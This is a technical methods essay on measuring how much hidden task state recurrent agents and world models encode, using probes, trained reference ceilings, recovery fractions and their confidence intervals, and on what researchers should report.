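The choice of λ can determine whether the hidden state contains the information at all. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, trained recurrent world models, which predict how an environment will develop. In one environment, a coefficient fixed for each episode controls how strongly a signal depends on its previous value. No single observation reveals the coefficient, but products of successive observations predict it with an R-squared of 0.81.

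Linear and MLP probes could not recover the coefficient from models trained only to predict the next observation. Using the coefficient would have reduced their prediction loss by only about 0.3%, so training did little to favor encoding it. Vakalis then added a head to predict the coefficient. With the default weight, one run reached an R-squared of 0.78 on held-out episodes, but another memorized the training episodes and scored about zero. Raising the weight tenfold brought the second run to 0.73 and increased its prediction loss by less than 1%.

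With the default λ, this reference could have been 0.78 or zero depending on the random seed. An experimenter should therefore try several values of λ and several seeds, and choose λ by a rule fixed in advance. For a ceiling on probe scores, the natural rule seems to be to choose the λ with the highest average probe score on validation episodes, then measure the final score on fresh episodes. Allchin's preprint does not state its λ, so we cannot tell whether a different value would have raised its reference.

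The training budget matters in the same way. In another of Vakalis's experiments, a model had to infer a parameter from how a system responded over time. None of 20 runs passed the threshold for a readable parameter after 4,000 training steps, but 9 of 20 did after 16,000. Giving the reference and the agent the same budget isolates the effect of the labels. Training the reference for longer gives a better estimate of what the architecture can reach, but the agent's shortfall then also reflects its shorter training.

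When the history does not determine the state, a low score may also be close to the Bayes-optimal limit. *SkyNet* (2026) added auxiliary heads to an agent for a card game. Its best representation predicted the sum of the player's own hidden cards with an R-squared of 0.076 and the sum of the opponent's with 0.168. The baseline did not achieve a positive R-squared on both. If the cards are mostly unpredictable from the play so far, even an exact filter might not score much higher.

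### Testing the label "upper bound"

Allchin calls the privileged auxiliary "an upper bound, not deployable". "Not deployable" applies to the training, which needs true state labels that are usually unavailable outside a simulator. The trained network could run without those labels once the auxiliary head is removed.

The first part is too strong. Like supervised capacity, the reference is only a lower bound on the best weights' score, so another training method could score higher.

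More privileged information also does not necessarily produce a better network. In *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), critics given carefully chosen parts of the state could match or outperform critics given the full state.

Sharoni and Sabato studied a different method, in which privileged information helps decide which training examples to ignore. They show that its worst-case guarantees can improve on those of ordinary training only if the functions of the privileged information are at most about as complex as those of the ordinary input. Their result does not cover auxiliary losses, but it is another reason not to assume that privileged training is the best possible.

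Allchin's own results show how close other methods can come. The table gives probe gaps for GRU agents, and its first row covers two ways of assigning the final reward to earlier actions.

| Training | Parity | Modulo-3 counter |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with the usual reward | 0.13–0.20 | 0.21–0.34 |
| Privileged auxiliary | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Shaping from the oracle value | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Shaping scored slightly higher than the reference on parity and slightly lower on the modulo-3 counter. The differences were 0.01 to 0.02 and shaping had five runs, so it is safest to call this a tie. In a separate set of runs, PPO with the usual reward also averaged 0.36 on the modulo-3 counter, so matching the reference did not require privileged information.

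The result for parity is a little puzzling. If Φ accounts for the number of steps left, it equals 0.75, parity's best achievable reward, in both states until the last step. Shaping should then give very little information about earlier actions. The higher probe gap might come from the larger reward signal at the end, or Φ may have been defined differently.

Allchin also tested whether an agent could match the reference without state labels. On the modulo-5 counter, he kept the extra input, a symbol that shows the true state with probability β, and added a head to predict each symbol before it appeared.

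The reward column gives the percentage of the best achievable success rate:

| Condition | Reward | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0, with prediction loss | 50% | 0.14 |
| β = 0.10, observations alone | 90% | 0.38 |
| β = 0.10, with prediction loss | 93% | 0.47 |
| Privileged auxiliary, no extra symbol | 98% | 0.47 |

The prediction loss added 0.09 to the probe gap, less than the 0.24 that the observations added. It also raised reward on much longer sequences from 61% to 80% of the optimum, though results there varied more between runs.

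The prediction loss worked even though each symbol gave little information about the state. If the extra symbol has five possible values, one for each state, then at β = 0.10 it matches the true state 28% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Over millions of steps, this seems to be enough for a GRU to learn the counter.

The tie at 0.47 shows that a method without state labels can match the privileged reference, but the first agent observed an extra symbol that the reference did not. A stricter test would replace that symbol with noise and probe both agents.

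The agents' own play may also explain the tie. Suppose an agent on this counter always takes the shortest route to remainder 0, the accepting state, when it controls the symbol. Random symbols follow the same route half the time, so each step follows it with probability 0.75. In the long run, the counter is at remainder 0 for 53% of steps, so always guessing 0 is 53% accurate and even a perfect probe has a gap of only 0.47.

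Both agents may therefore encode the state almost perfectly. Another of Allchin's results is consistent with this. The PPO agents had an average probe gap of 0.24 on this counter and a headroom recovery of 0.48, which suggests that a perfect probe would have had a gap of about 0.50. Under random play, a perfect probe would have a gap of about 0.80, because the five remainders are about equally common.

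An agent that knows the state can steer more successfully, so a privileged auxiliary can raise accuracy while lowering the largest possible probe gap. An agent that steers less could therefore beat the reference's probe gap without encoding the state any better. On parity, where steering before the last step brings no benefit, the difference between 0.28 and 0.30 could easily come from how the agents happened to play. Probing both networks on the same random-play sequences would remove this problem.

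The privileged-auxiliary reference estimates what the task's own training set-up reaches, for a given λ and budget, once state labels are added. It is more useful than supervised capacity for judging how much an agent lost because its reward carried too little information about the state, but supervised capacity is a better guide to what the architecture can hold.

### When the target covers only part of the state

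A head that predicts the full state gives feedback about every part of it, but a head that predicts a single number, such as expected reward, may not. Vakalis measured how much this matters in a world model whose images showed four slowly changing coordinates and a large, irrelevant pattern that competed for the model's capacity. The heads had to use the same part of the model's state that the probe read.

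| Source of the reading | R-squared for the four coordinates |
|---|---|
| Model trained with one scalar value target | 0.10 |
| Model trained with the full target | 0.765 |
| The images themselves | about 0.85 |

The last row shows that the input contained the coordinates, so training on the scalar target must be why the model left most of them out. The 0.85 measures what a linear probe can read from an image. It is not a strict upper bound, because a nonlinear model with memory may make the coordinates easier to read. In a related test, increasing the weight of the head raised the model's R-squared from 0.547 to 0.877.

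The scalar target was a weighted sum of the four coordinates. A model can predict such a sum without representing the coordinates separately, since changes that cancel out in the sum have no effect on the loss. Vakalis calls the number of independent combinations in a target its supervision rank. If L contains the coordinates and the target is Y = UᵀL, then

```
supervision rank = rank(Uᵀ Σ_L U)
```

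where Σ_L is the covariance matrix of the coordinates. A target made up of L₁, L₂ and L₁ + L₂ has three outputs but a rank of only 2, because the third is the sum of the others.

The rank sets a limit because a linear head can learn only from the covariance between the target and z, the part of the model's state that the head reads. This covariance equals UᵀΣ_{L,z}, where Σ_{L,z} is the covariance between the coordinates and z, so its rank cannot exceed the supervision rank. Raising λ scales up the same errors but adds no new combinations.

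We can use this to check the first result. If the four coordinates vary equally and independently, reading one combination of them perfectly gives an average R-squared of 0.25 across all four. The model's R-squared for the combination it was trained on was 0.487, which would contribute about 0.12 to that average, close to the 0.10 that Vakalis found.

The two models in this comparison also differed in head type and target encoding. Vakalis therefore kept the head type fixed and varied the target's rank from one to four. The number of coordinates the probe could read rose with the rank, also from one to four. Giving a rank-one target more weight still added only one readable coordinate, and the effect disappeared when the targets were shuffled.

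Heads that predicted value gave the same pattern. The R-squared for all four coordinates rose with the rank, from 0.11 to 0.27, 0.47 and 0.55. The total loss from these heads also rose with the rank, so the exact gains in R-squared are less reliable than the number of coordinates.

The limit applies only to what the head adds. When each observation showed all four coordinates, a model trained only to reconstruct its observations encoded all four, so a value target added nothing. A nonlinear reward can also depend on several combinations, and Vakalis does not claim that the simple count holds for such rewards.

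For an automaton, a head that predicts each of k states has a rank of up to k − 1, the number of directions that the state indicators span. A head that predicts only whether the current state is accepting has a rank of 1. It could still lead a recurrent network to learn more than the current acceptance label, because predicting acceptance at later steps requires the network to distinguish states that share a label now. But it trains the network less directly to make every state linearly readable, so it would make a weaker reference.

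### Training on one source of information alone

Some tasks give a network more than one way to learn the same fact. The network may rely on one and neglect another, so a low score for the neglected one is weak evidence that the network could not have used it. Vakalis tested this with a parameter that a model could read from individual observations or infer from the system's response over time.

When both sources were available, the model relied on the direct one, even in a setting where removing the information about the system's response would have increased the training loss more. Vakalis then trained the same kind of model without the direct source, and a probe recovered the parameter with an R-squared of 0.897. The model could therefore have learned from the response over time, and the low score for this source came from competition with the direct one.

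A second test used a recurrent model that had not learned to infer the parameter from the response when trained only on prediction. Its R-squared values were about −0.03. After supervised training on the parameter, every measured value was above 0.92, so the architecture could represent the parameter.

The same method would help interpret Allchin's modulo-5 experiment, where an agent can determine the state by counting the ordinary symbols or reading the extra one. Training one network with only the ordinary symbols and another with only the extra symbol, both with the privileged auxiliary, would give a separate reference for each source. Replacing one source with noise at test time would show how much the original agent relied on it.

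## Estimating and reporting the recovery fraction

Once an experimenter has a probe score S, a floor F and a ceiling C, the recovery fraction is

```
R = (S − F) / (C − F)
```

S and F are always estimates, and so is C unless it is known from theory. Division can magnify their errors, so a fraction such as 0.52 means little without an uncertainty interval and some information about the individual runs.

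### How errors enter the fraction

The score varies with the training seed, the checkpoint (the saved weights being probed), and the episodes used to fit and test the probe. A trained reference varies for the same reasons. Majority accuracy varies with the test episodes and, if they are on-policy, with how the agent plays.

The choice of checkpoint can greatly change the probe's accuracy. In one of Allchin's language-model runs, two checkpoints 15 iterations apart earned 96% and 86% of the best achievable reward. The probe's balanced accuracy was 1.00 at the first and 0.46 at the second. For the GRUs, Allchin always probes the final checkpoint, which rules out picking a favourable one.

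Both sides of a comparison also need to use results from the intended checkpoint. *Checkpoint Reload Explains Most of the Measured State Gap* (2026) describes a comparison in which the stored results came from a network's last checkpoint and the baseline came from its best one. This kind of mismatch can be mistaken for a difference in what two networks represent.

If the errors are small and independent, the standard error of the fraction is roughly

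```
e_R ≈ √( e_S² + R² e_C² + (1 − R)² e_F² ) / (C − F)
```

where e_S, e_C and e_F are the standard errors of the score, ceiling and floor. An error in the ceiling matters most when recovery is high, and an error in the floor matters most when it is low. All of them grow as the ceiling approaches the floor. A standard error of 0.02 in the score becomes 0.04 in the fraction if the range is 0.50, but 0.20 if the range is 0.10.

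Some studies omit the floor from the recovery fraction. *Frozen but Not Always Accessible* (2026), which probes language models trained on DNA, defines recovery as the frozen probe's score divided by the score of a fine-tuned model. This is reasonable for the tasks it scores with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for uninformative guessing, but riskier for those it scores with F1. If half the examples are positive, a probe that has learned nothing and always answers "positive" gets an F1 of 0.67. Against a fine-tuned score of 0.95, that would count as 70% recovery.

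The same paper marks fine-tuned scores that it took from published results and does not treat them as controlled comparisons. A ceiling from someone else's experiment may reflect a different data split or training budget, and no interval around the fraction will account for that difference.

### Averaging over seeds

With several seeds, an experimenter can divide the agent's average gap by the reference's average gap (a ratio of means) or calculate a fraction for each seed and average the fractions (a mean of ratios). The results can differ a lot. Suppose the agent's gap is 0.20 on each of two seeds, while the reference's gap is 0.40 on one and 0.05 on the other. The two fractions are 0.50 and 4.00, so the mean of ratios is 2.25. The ratio of means is 0.20 / 0.225 = 0.89.

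The mean of ratios is so high because one failed reference run produced a tiny denominator. For a single task, the ratio of means is safer, and Allchin reports it. But across tasks, it gives more weight to those with a wide range. If an average across tasks is needed at all, it makes more sense to calculate one ratio of means per task and then average those ratios.

Fractions above 1 are awkward and tempting to round down. Neuroscientists have met the same problem when comparing a model's score with a noise ceiling, which is an estimate of the best score that noise in the recorded responses allows. Even a perfect model cannot predict these responses exactly, because a neuron responds differently each time it receives the same stimulus.

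*The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model* (Pospisil, Bair and colleagues, 2021) reports a simulation of neurons whose true average responses a model predicted perfectly. With 362 stimuli and four repetitions of each, the uncorrected squared correlation averaged 0.67, well below the true value of 1. The corrected estimate averaged 1.00, and 90% of its values lay between 0.93 and 1.07. About half the estimates exceeded 1, and capping them at 1 would have pulled the average below the true value.

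If an agent truly matches its reference, noise will put the estimated recovery fraction above 1 about half the time, so clipping estimates at 1 would make the agent look slightly worse than it is. Clipping would also hide fractions well above 1, which may show that the reference was poorly trained or that the two networks produced different test data.

The correction itself needs checking. When Pospisil and colleagues compared their estimator with published alternatives, one common normalisation averaged 1.04 when the true value was 0.5. A reader who saw only the 1.04 would have concluded that the model explained everything there was to explain.

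A noise ceiling can also become too small to divide by. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* divides each neuron's correlation by

```
CC_max = √( (N · Var(ȳ) − average Var(y)) / ((N − 1) · Var(ȳ)) )
```

where y is the neuron's response on one repetition, ȳ is its average over N repetitions, and the variances are across the stimulus. If a neuron's response is pure noise, averaging reduces the variance by a factor of N, so the two terms in the numerator nearly cancel. Their difference can even be negative by chance, in which case the ceiling does not exist.

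Pospisil and colleagues found many neurons for which the confidence interval covered the whole range from 0 to 1. They recommend checking a recording's signal-to-noise ratio before using it to judge a model. In some data sets, up to about 40% of the recordings failed even a lenient criterion. For a recurrent network, the experimenter could likewise set a minimum distance between floor and ceiling in advance and, for tasks below that minimum, report only the raw scores.

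### An interval for the modulo-5 counter

Allchin's modulo-5 counter shows how wide the uncertainty can be. Five PPO agents had an average probe gap of 0.24, with a 95% interval of ±0.16, and the privileged-auxiliary reference had a gap of about 0.47. The reported fraction is 0.52. If we treat the reference as exact, the ends of the interval are

```
(0.24 − 0.16) / 0.47 = 0.17
(0.24 + 0.16) / 0.47 = 0.85
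```

The agents may therefore have recovered anywhere from a sixth to most of what the reference did. A separate run with three seeds had an average gap of 0.17, which gives a fraction of 0.36, well within this interval. Differences in how the agents and the reference play may also account for part of the ratio.

The reference has errors too. A standard way to include them is Fieller's interval, named after the statistician Edgar Fieller. Let a be the agent's gap and b the reference's gap. If the true ratio is R, then a − R·b should be zero apart from noise. Fieller's interval contains every value of R for which this difference is small enough to be due to chance:

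```
(a − R b)² ≤ h_a² + R² h_b² − 2 R ρ h_a h_b
```

Here h_a and h_b are the half-widths of the 95% intervals for the two gaps, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Replacing ≤ with = gives a quadratic equation in R, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval.

Allchin's table of ratios gives no interval for the reference, so the half-widths and correlations below are hypothetical:

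| Half-width for the reference | Correlation | Interval for the fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.17 to 0.85 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.17 to 0.86 |
| 0.16 | 0 | 0.17 to 0.99 |
| 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.23 to 0.72 |

A small error in the reference hardly matters here because the agents vary so much. If the reference varied as much as the agents, the upper end would rise to 0.99.

Fieller's interval also shows when a fraction is useless. Suppose the agent's gap is 0.05 and the reference's is 0.10, each with a half-width of 0.08 and independent errors. The interval for the fraction then runs from −0.35 to 3.12. If the reference's half-width were 0.10 or more, we could not tell the reference from the floor, and the interval would be unbounded. That is appropriate, because the experiment would not have established a ceiling.

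### Resampling seeds and episodes

The bootstrap is more flexible than Fieller's formula. It estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing data and recalculating the result. For a recovery fraction, the steps are:

1. Draw as many training seeds as the experiment had, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each seed drawn, draw whole test episodes with replacement.
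3. Recalculate the average score, floor and ceiling, and then the fraction.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

Seeds are drawn first because the main question is usually what would happen if someone trained the agents again. Drawing only single time steps would treat thousands of steps from one run as independent evidence and produce a very narrow interval around a result that might not hold for another seed.

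The probe's fitting and test data also need to come from separate episodes. *Checkpoint Reload Explains Most of the Measured State Gap* did not split its data this way, and describes its probes' R-squared values of 0.91 and 0.88 as optimistic. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), which studies an LSTM that steers a drone, fits its reference probes on episodes from 250 seeds and scores them on episodes from 250 others.

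The drone study also shows why the agent and the reference each need their own probe. After a pilot has temporarily taken control, a probe fitted on uninterrupted flights may do worse either because the LSTM has lost information or because its hidden states have shifted to a region where the old probe no longer fits. Fitting a separate probe for each condition rules out the second explanation. Hidden states can differ much more between two separately trained networks, which need not represent the same state along the same directions.

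If the agent and the reference share seeds or test episodes, the bootstrap should resample them in pairs. Any luck that affects both, such as an easy set of test episodes, then partly cancels out. The last row of the Fieller table shows the possible gain, although two networks that share a training seed may not vary together.

In *State of Mind*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) show the effect of pairing on real data. They tested models that predict brain activity while people watch films, and resampled whole individuals in their bootstrap. On one forecasting task, their model explained 6.6% of the variance (interval 6.2 to 7.0) and a simpler linear model explained 6.2% (5.8 to 6.5). The intervals overlap, but the difference was still significant in a paired comparison, because both models were tested on the same people.

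Five seeds is a small sample for any of these methods. There are only 126 ways to draw five seeds with replacement if order does not matter, and the bootstrap tends to understate variation in samples this small. A conventional t interval for five runs would be about 1.6 times as wide as a simple bootstrap interval. For the modulo-5 counter, this would widen ±0.16 to about ±0.25, and the fraction's interval from 0.17 to 0.85 to roughly −0.02 to 1.04. The t interval assumes roughly normal results, which may not hold here, but the comparison suggests that the original interval may be too narrow.

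Pospisil and colleagues found in simulations that ordinary bootstrap intervals were centred too low and contained the true value far less often than they should have. Simulating data with a known recovery fraction is a good way to check whether an interval can be trusted.

The simple calculation for Allchin's other counters shows which comparisons the data support. The reference gaps below are calculated from the reported ratios, except for the modulo-5 counter. The intervals again exclude errors in the reference.

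| Counter | PPO gap | Reference gap | Reported fraction | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulo 2 | 0.26 ± 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.81 to 0.87 |
| Modulo 3 | 0.36 ± 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.92 to 1.08 |
| Modulo 5 | 0.24 ± 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.17 to 0.85 |
| Modulo 7 | 0.30 ± 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.29 to 0.94 |
| Modulo 9 | 0.33 ± 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 to 0.70 |
| Modulo 11 | 0.19 ± 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.20 to 0.43 |

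Allchin concludes that reward recovers a shrinking share of the state as the counter grows. Recovery clearly drops from the two smallest counters to the largest, but the order of the three in the middle is unclear. With only five seeds per counter, we cannot tell whether recovery declines steadily or falls once and then stays roughly level until the modulo-11 counter.

### When only some runs learn the state

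A mean also hides the pattern of results across seeds. Here are two sets of five probe gaps that both average 0.24:

- 0.46, 0.46, 0.09, 0.09, 0.09
- 0.48, 0.36, 0.24, 0.12, 0.00

Both sets would have a bootstrap interval of about ±0.15, close to the modulo-5 counter's. In the first set, two agents essentially match the reference and three learn little. Calling this "half recovery" would be misleading, because no agent recovers half.

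The three-seed run of the modulo-5 counter is ambiguous in the same way. Its gaps had a mean of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.16, which could come from one agent at 0.40 and two at 0.06, or from three agents spaced evenly from about −0.03 to 0.37.

Reinforcement learning researchers have long used normalised scores of this kind. In Atari games, 0 usually stands for random play and 1 for a human player. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues criticised how researchers summarise such scores in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), because averages from a handful of runs can easily misrank algorithms. Among other things, they recommend a performance profile, which gives the share of runs that score above each threshold.

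With a reference gap of 0.47, the profiles of the two sets above look quite different:

| Recovery fraction of at least | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.50 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 0.75 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.90 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The first column of results stays flat because no run lies between the two groups. Allchin's threshold sweep resembles a performance profile, but it counts automata by their average recovery, so it cannot show a split between seeds. With only five seeds, listing all five values is easiest.

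### When the endpoints move

A fraction can change because its floor or ceiling has changed. Research on weak-to-strong generalisation offers a good example. In these experiments, a small model learns from correct labels and then labels data for a larger model. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the measure that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, called performance gap recovered (PGR):

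```
PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)
```

The floor is the small model's performance, and the ceiling is the large model's performance when trained on correct labels. This measure closely resembles a recovery fraction with a trained reference, and later users soon encountered its limits.

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) notes that PGR is invalid when the weak model beats the strong ceiling, and leaves those cells blank in its results table. Even when PGR is valid, the gap between the weak floor and the strong ceiling can be small. One of the paper's strong ceilings on GSM8K, a school maths dataset, had an accuracy of only 0.074. The gap could be no larger than that, so a change of one percentage point in the student's accuracy would change its PGR by about 0.14 or more.

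*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports that the variation in performance gap recovered (PGR) across weak models gave no meaningful insight. One reason could be that the floor changes with each weak model. If a student scores 0.70 and the ceiling is 0.80, PGR is 0.50 with a weak model at 0.60 but 0.67 with one at 0.50. The lesson for probing is to print the floor and ceiling next to every fraction, and to omit the fraction where the two are too close or the floor is above the ceiling.

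*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) supplements PGR with a second ratio, which compares the student with the same strong model trained on the few correct labels available. This helps because weak supervision can yield a high PGR without outperforming training on those labels. An equivalent for an agent would be to report how much of the same range a simple baseline, such as an untrained GRU, recovers.

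If several ceilings are defensible, it is honest to report a range. *Linking retinal sampling in neural encoding models to temporal profiles*, a study of human brain responses, split ten repetitions of each stimulus into two halves. Its lower estimate of the noise ceiling is the correlation between the averages of the two halves. Its upper estimate is the correlation between one half's average and the average of all ten repetitions. The upper estimate is higher partly because the ten repetitions include that half.

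For a recurrent network, the range can run from the best score its architecture has reached to the Bayes-optimal limit. On the modulo-5 counter, the agents recover 0.52 of the gap to the privileged reference and 0.48 of the gap to a perfect reading, so the choice of upper limit makes little difference. The data matter more, since the second fraction falls from 0.48 on the agents' own play to 0.26 on random play.

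If an experimenter picks a ceiling after seeing the results, the report should clearly say so. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested linear probes that detect deception in a language model. Across ten data sets, the standard probe averaged an AUC of 0.689, and the best single probe averaged 0.721. Choosing the best of many probes separately for each data set raised the average to 0.797, but this choice used the test results.

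With 0.797 as the ceiling, the best single probe recovers 0.032 / 0.108 = 0.30 of the possible improvement. Probes trained on examples from each data set reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. If their average were 0.99, using it as the ceiling would reduce the fraction to 0.11. Natarajan and colleagues report both sets of results, but a reader who saw only "30% of the ceiling" could not tell which ceiling was used.

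The ceiling can even be the network's own score. Wei and colleagues report that about 100 of the 2,048 dimensions in their brain model's latent state recover 90% of its scores, where 100% is the score of a probe that reads all 2,048. On a task that tests whether the model can predict differences between a person's two viewings of the same film, the full probe explains only 5.5% of the variance, so 90% recovery means explaining about 5%.

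The result still shows that the readable information is concentrated in a small part of the latent state, but it doesn't show how much of the person's brain state the model has captured. Much of the difference between two viewings is probably measurement noise, so 5.5% might be a large share of what anyone could predict, but establishing that would require a separate noise ceiling.

### Use and mechanism

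Even a recovery fraction of 1 would not show that the agent uses the state to choose its actions.

To test whether the agent uses the information that the probe decodes, Allchin shifts the hidden state during play along the direction that the probe associates with a different task state. Allchin then checks whether the agent's preferred action changes to the one that the automaton's transition table predicts. For comparison, Allchin makes shifts of the same size in random directions.

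| Agents | Edits along the state direction | Edits in random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Seven agents trained with the privileged auxiliary | 0.32–0.68 | 0.00–0.21 |
| Five PPO agents on "ends with 101" | 0.04–0.47 | 0.04–0.07 |

The numbers are the share of cases in which the action changed as predicted. The agents trained with the privileged auxiliary clearly respond to the state direction. In the second task, which rewards an agent if the sequence ends with 101, the probe gap is high, at 0.65, but only three of the five agents responded more to the state direction than to random ones. A probe can therefore read the state similarly well in agents whose behaviour depends on the state direction to quite different degrees.

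A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one. The agent might store the state in several places, so that changing one has little effect, or the edit might be too small to change the agent's preferred action. Allchin therefore does not conclude that the two agents ignore the state.

A readable state does not guarantee good play either. In Allchin's language-model experiment, one agent's reward on a modulo-7 counter fell to 6% of the optimum, below the 18% that random play earns. A linear probe still read the state with a balanced accuracy of 0.78, where chance is at most 0.20.

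Mechanism is a further question: whether the network updates the state by the same rule as the real system. Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, tested this with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how electrical signals arise in a nerve cell. The cell's hidden state consists of three "gates", n, m and h, which control the flow of ions. Each gate moves towards a target that depends on the voltage. For m, the rule is

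```
dm/dt = (m_∞(V) − m) / τ(V)
```

where m_∞ is the target and τ is the time the gate takes to respond. The models learned to predict voltages and currents from their recent history, which GRUs compressed into a latent state. They never received the gates. After training, Zang and colleagues fitted a readout from the latent state and the voltage to the gates.

In experiments where the voltage is set from outside, the readout of a model with three latent dimensions predicted m with an R-squared of 0.992. The voltage alone gave 0.976. With that as the floor, the recovery fraction is (0.992 − 0.976) / (1 − 0.976) = 0.67, so the latent state still contributes substantially.

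Zang and colleagues then calculated how fast the decoded m would change under the model's own dynamics and compared this with the true equations at the same 39,616 points. R-squared was only 0.271. The test does not seem to explain the low value, since two sets of coordinates built from the known gates scored 0.995 and 0.970.

This is partly because the gate m responds quickly. An error of e in the decoded gate contributes e / τ to the error in its rate of change. If τ is 0.1 milliseconds, an error of 0.01 in m contributes 0.1 per millisecond. The readout and the model's dynamics add a second error, which can cancel the first or add to it, so models with nearly identical state scores can have very different dynamics.

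In another comparison, two models decoded the gates about equally well in new experiments, with R-squared values of 0.735 and 0.740, but only the first received the experimenter's intervention as an input. When the voltage was set from outside, the first model predicted the latent state's rate of change with an R-squared of 0.63, and the second with an R-squared of −0.12.

For an automaton, the rule to check is the transition table. If a probe is right at every step, the decoded states necessarily follow the table on the tested sequences. At a recovery of 0.5, the errors could occur on any transitions, so it would help to report the decoded next state separately for each combination of state and symbol.

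### What to report

A reader should be able to recalculate the fraction and judge how far to trust it. This requires the following:

- Define the task state, the type of probe and its input, and say which checkpoint the probe reads.
- State whether the test data come from the agent's own play or from random play, and use the same sequences for the agent and the reference if possible.
- Give the raw score, the floor and the ceiling along with the fraction.
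- Say whether the ceiling is a calculated limit, a trained reference, a published result or the network's own full score, and whether anyone chose it after seeing the test results.
- For a trained reference, give its training budget, its number of seeds and, for a privileged auxiliary, the weight λ of the state loss.
- Use a ratio of means for each task, and leave values below 0 and above 1 as they are.
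- Give an interval that resamples whole seeds and episodes, and say whether it includes errors in the ceiling.
- List the result for every seed.
- Omit the fraction if the interval for the distance from floor to ceiling includes zero.
- Report tests of use and mechanism separately.

For the modulo-5 counter, a report that follows most of this advice would be: "On their own play, five PPO agents had an average linear-probe gap of 0.24 over majority accuracy (95% bootstrap interval 0.08 to 0.40). This is 0.52 (0.17 to 0.85) of the 0.47 gap reached by a privileged-auxiliary reference. The second interval ignores errors in the reference, which is not a proven maximum. Headroom recovery was 0.48 on the agents' own play and 0.26 on random play."
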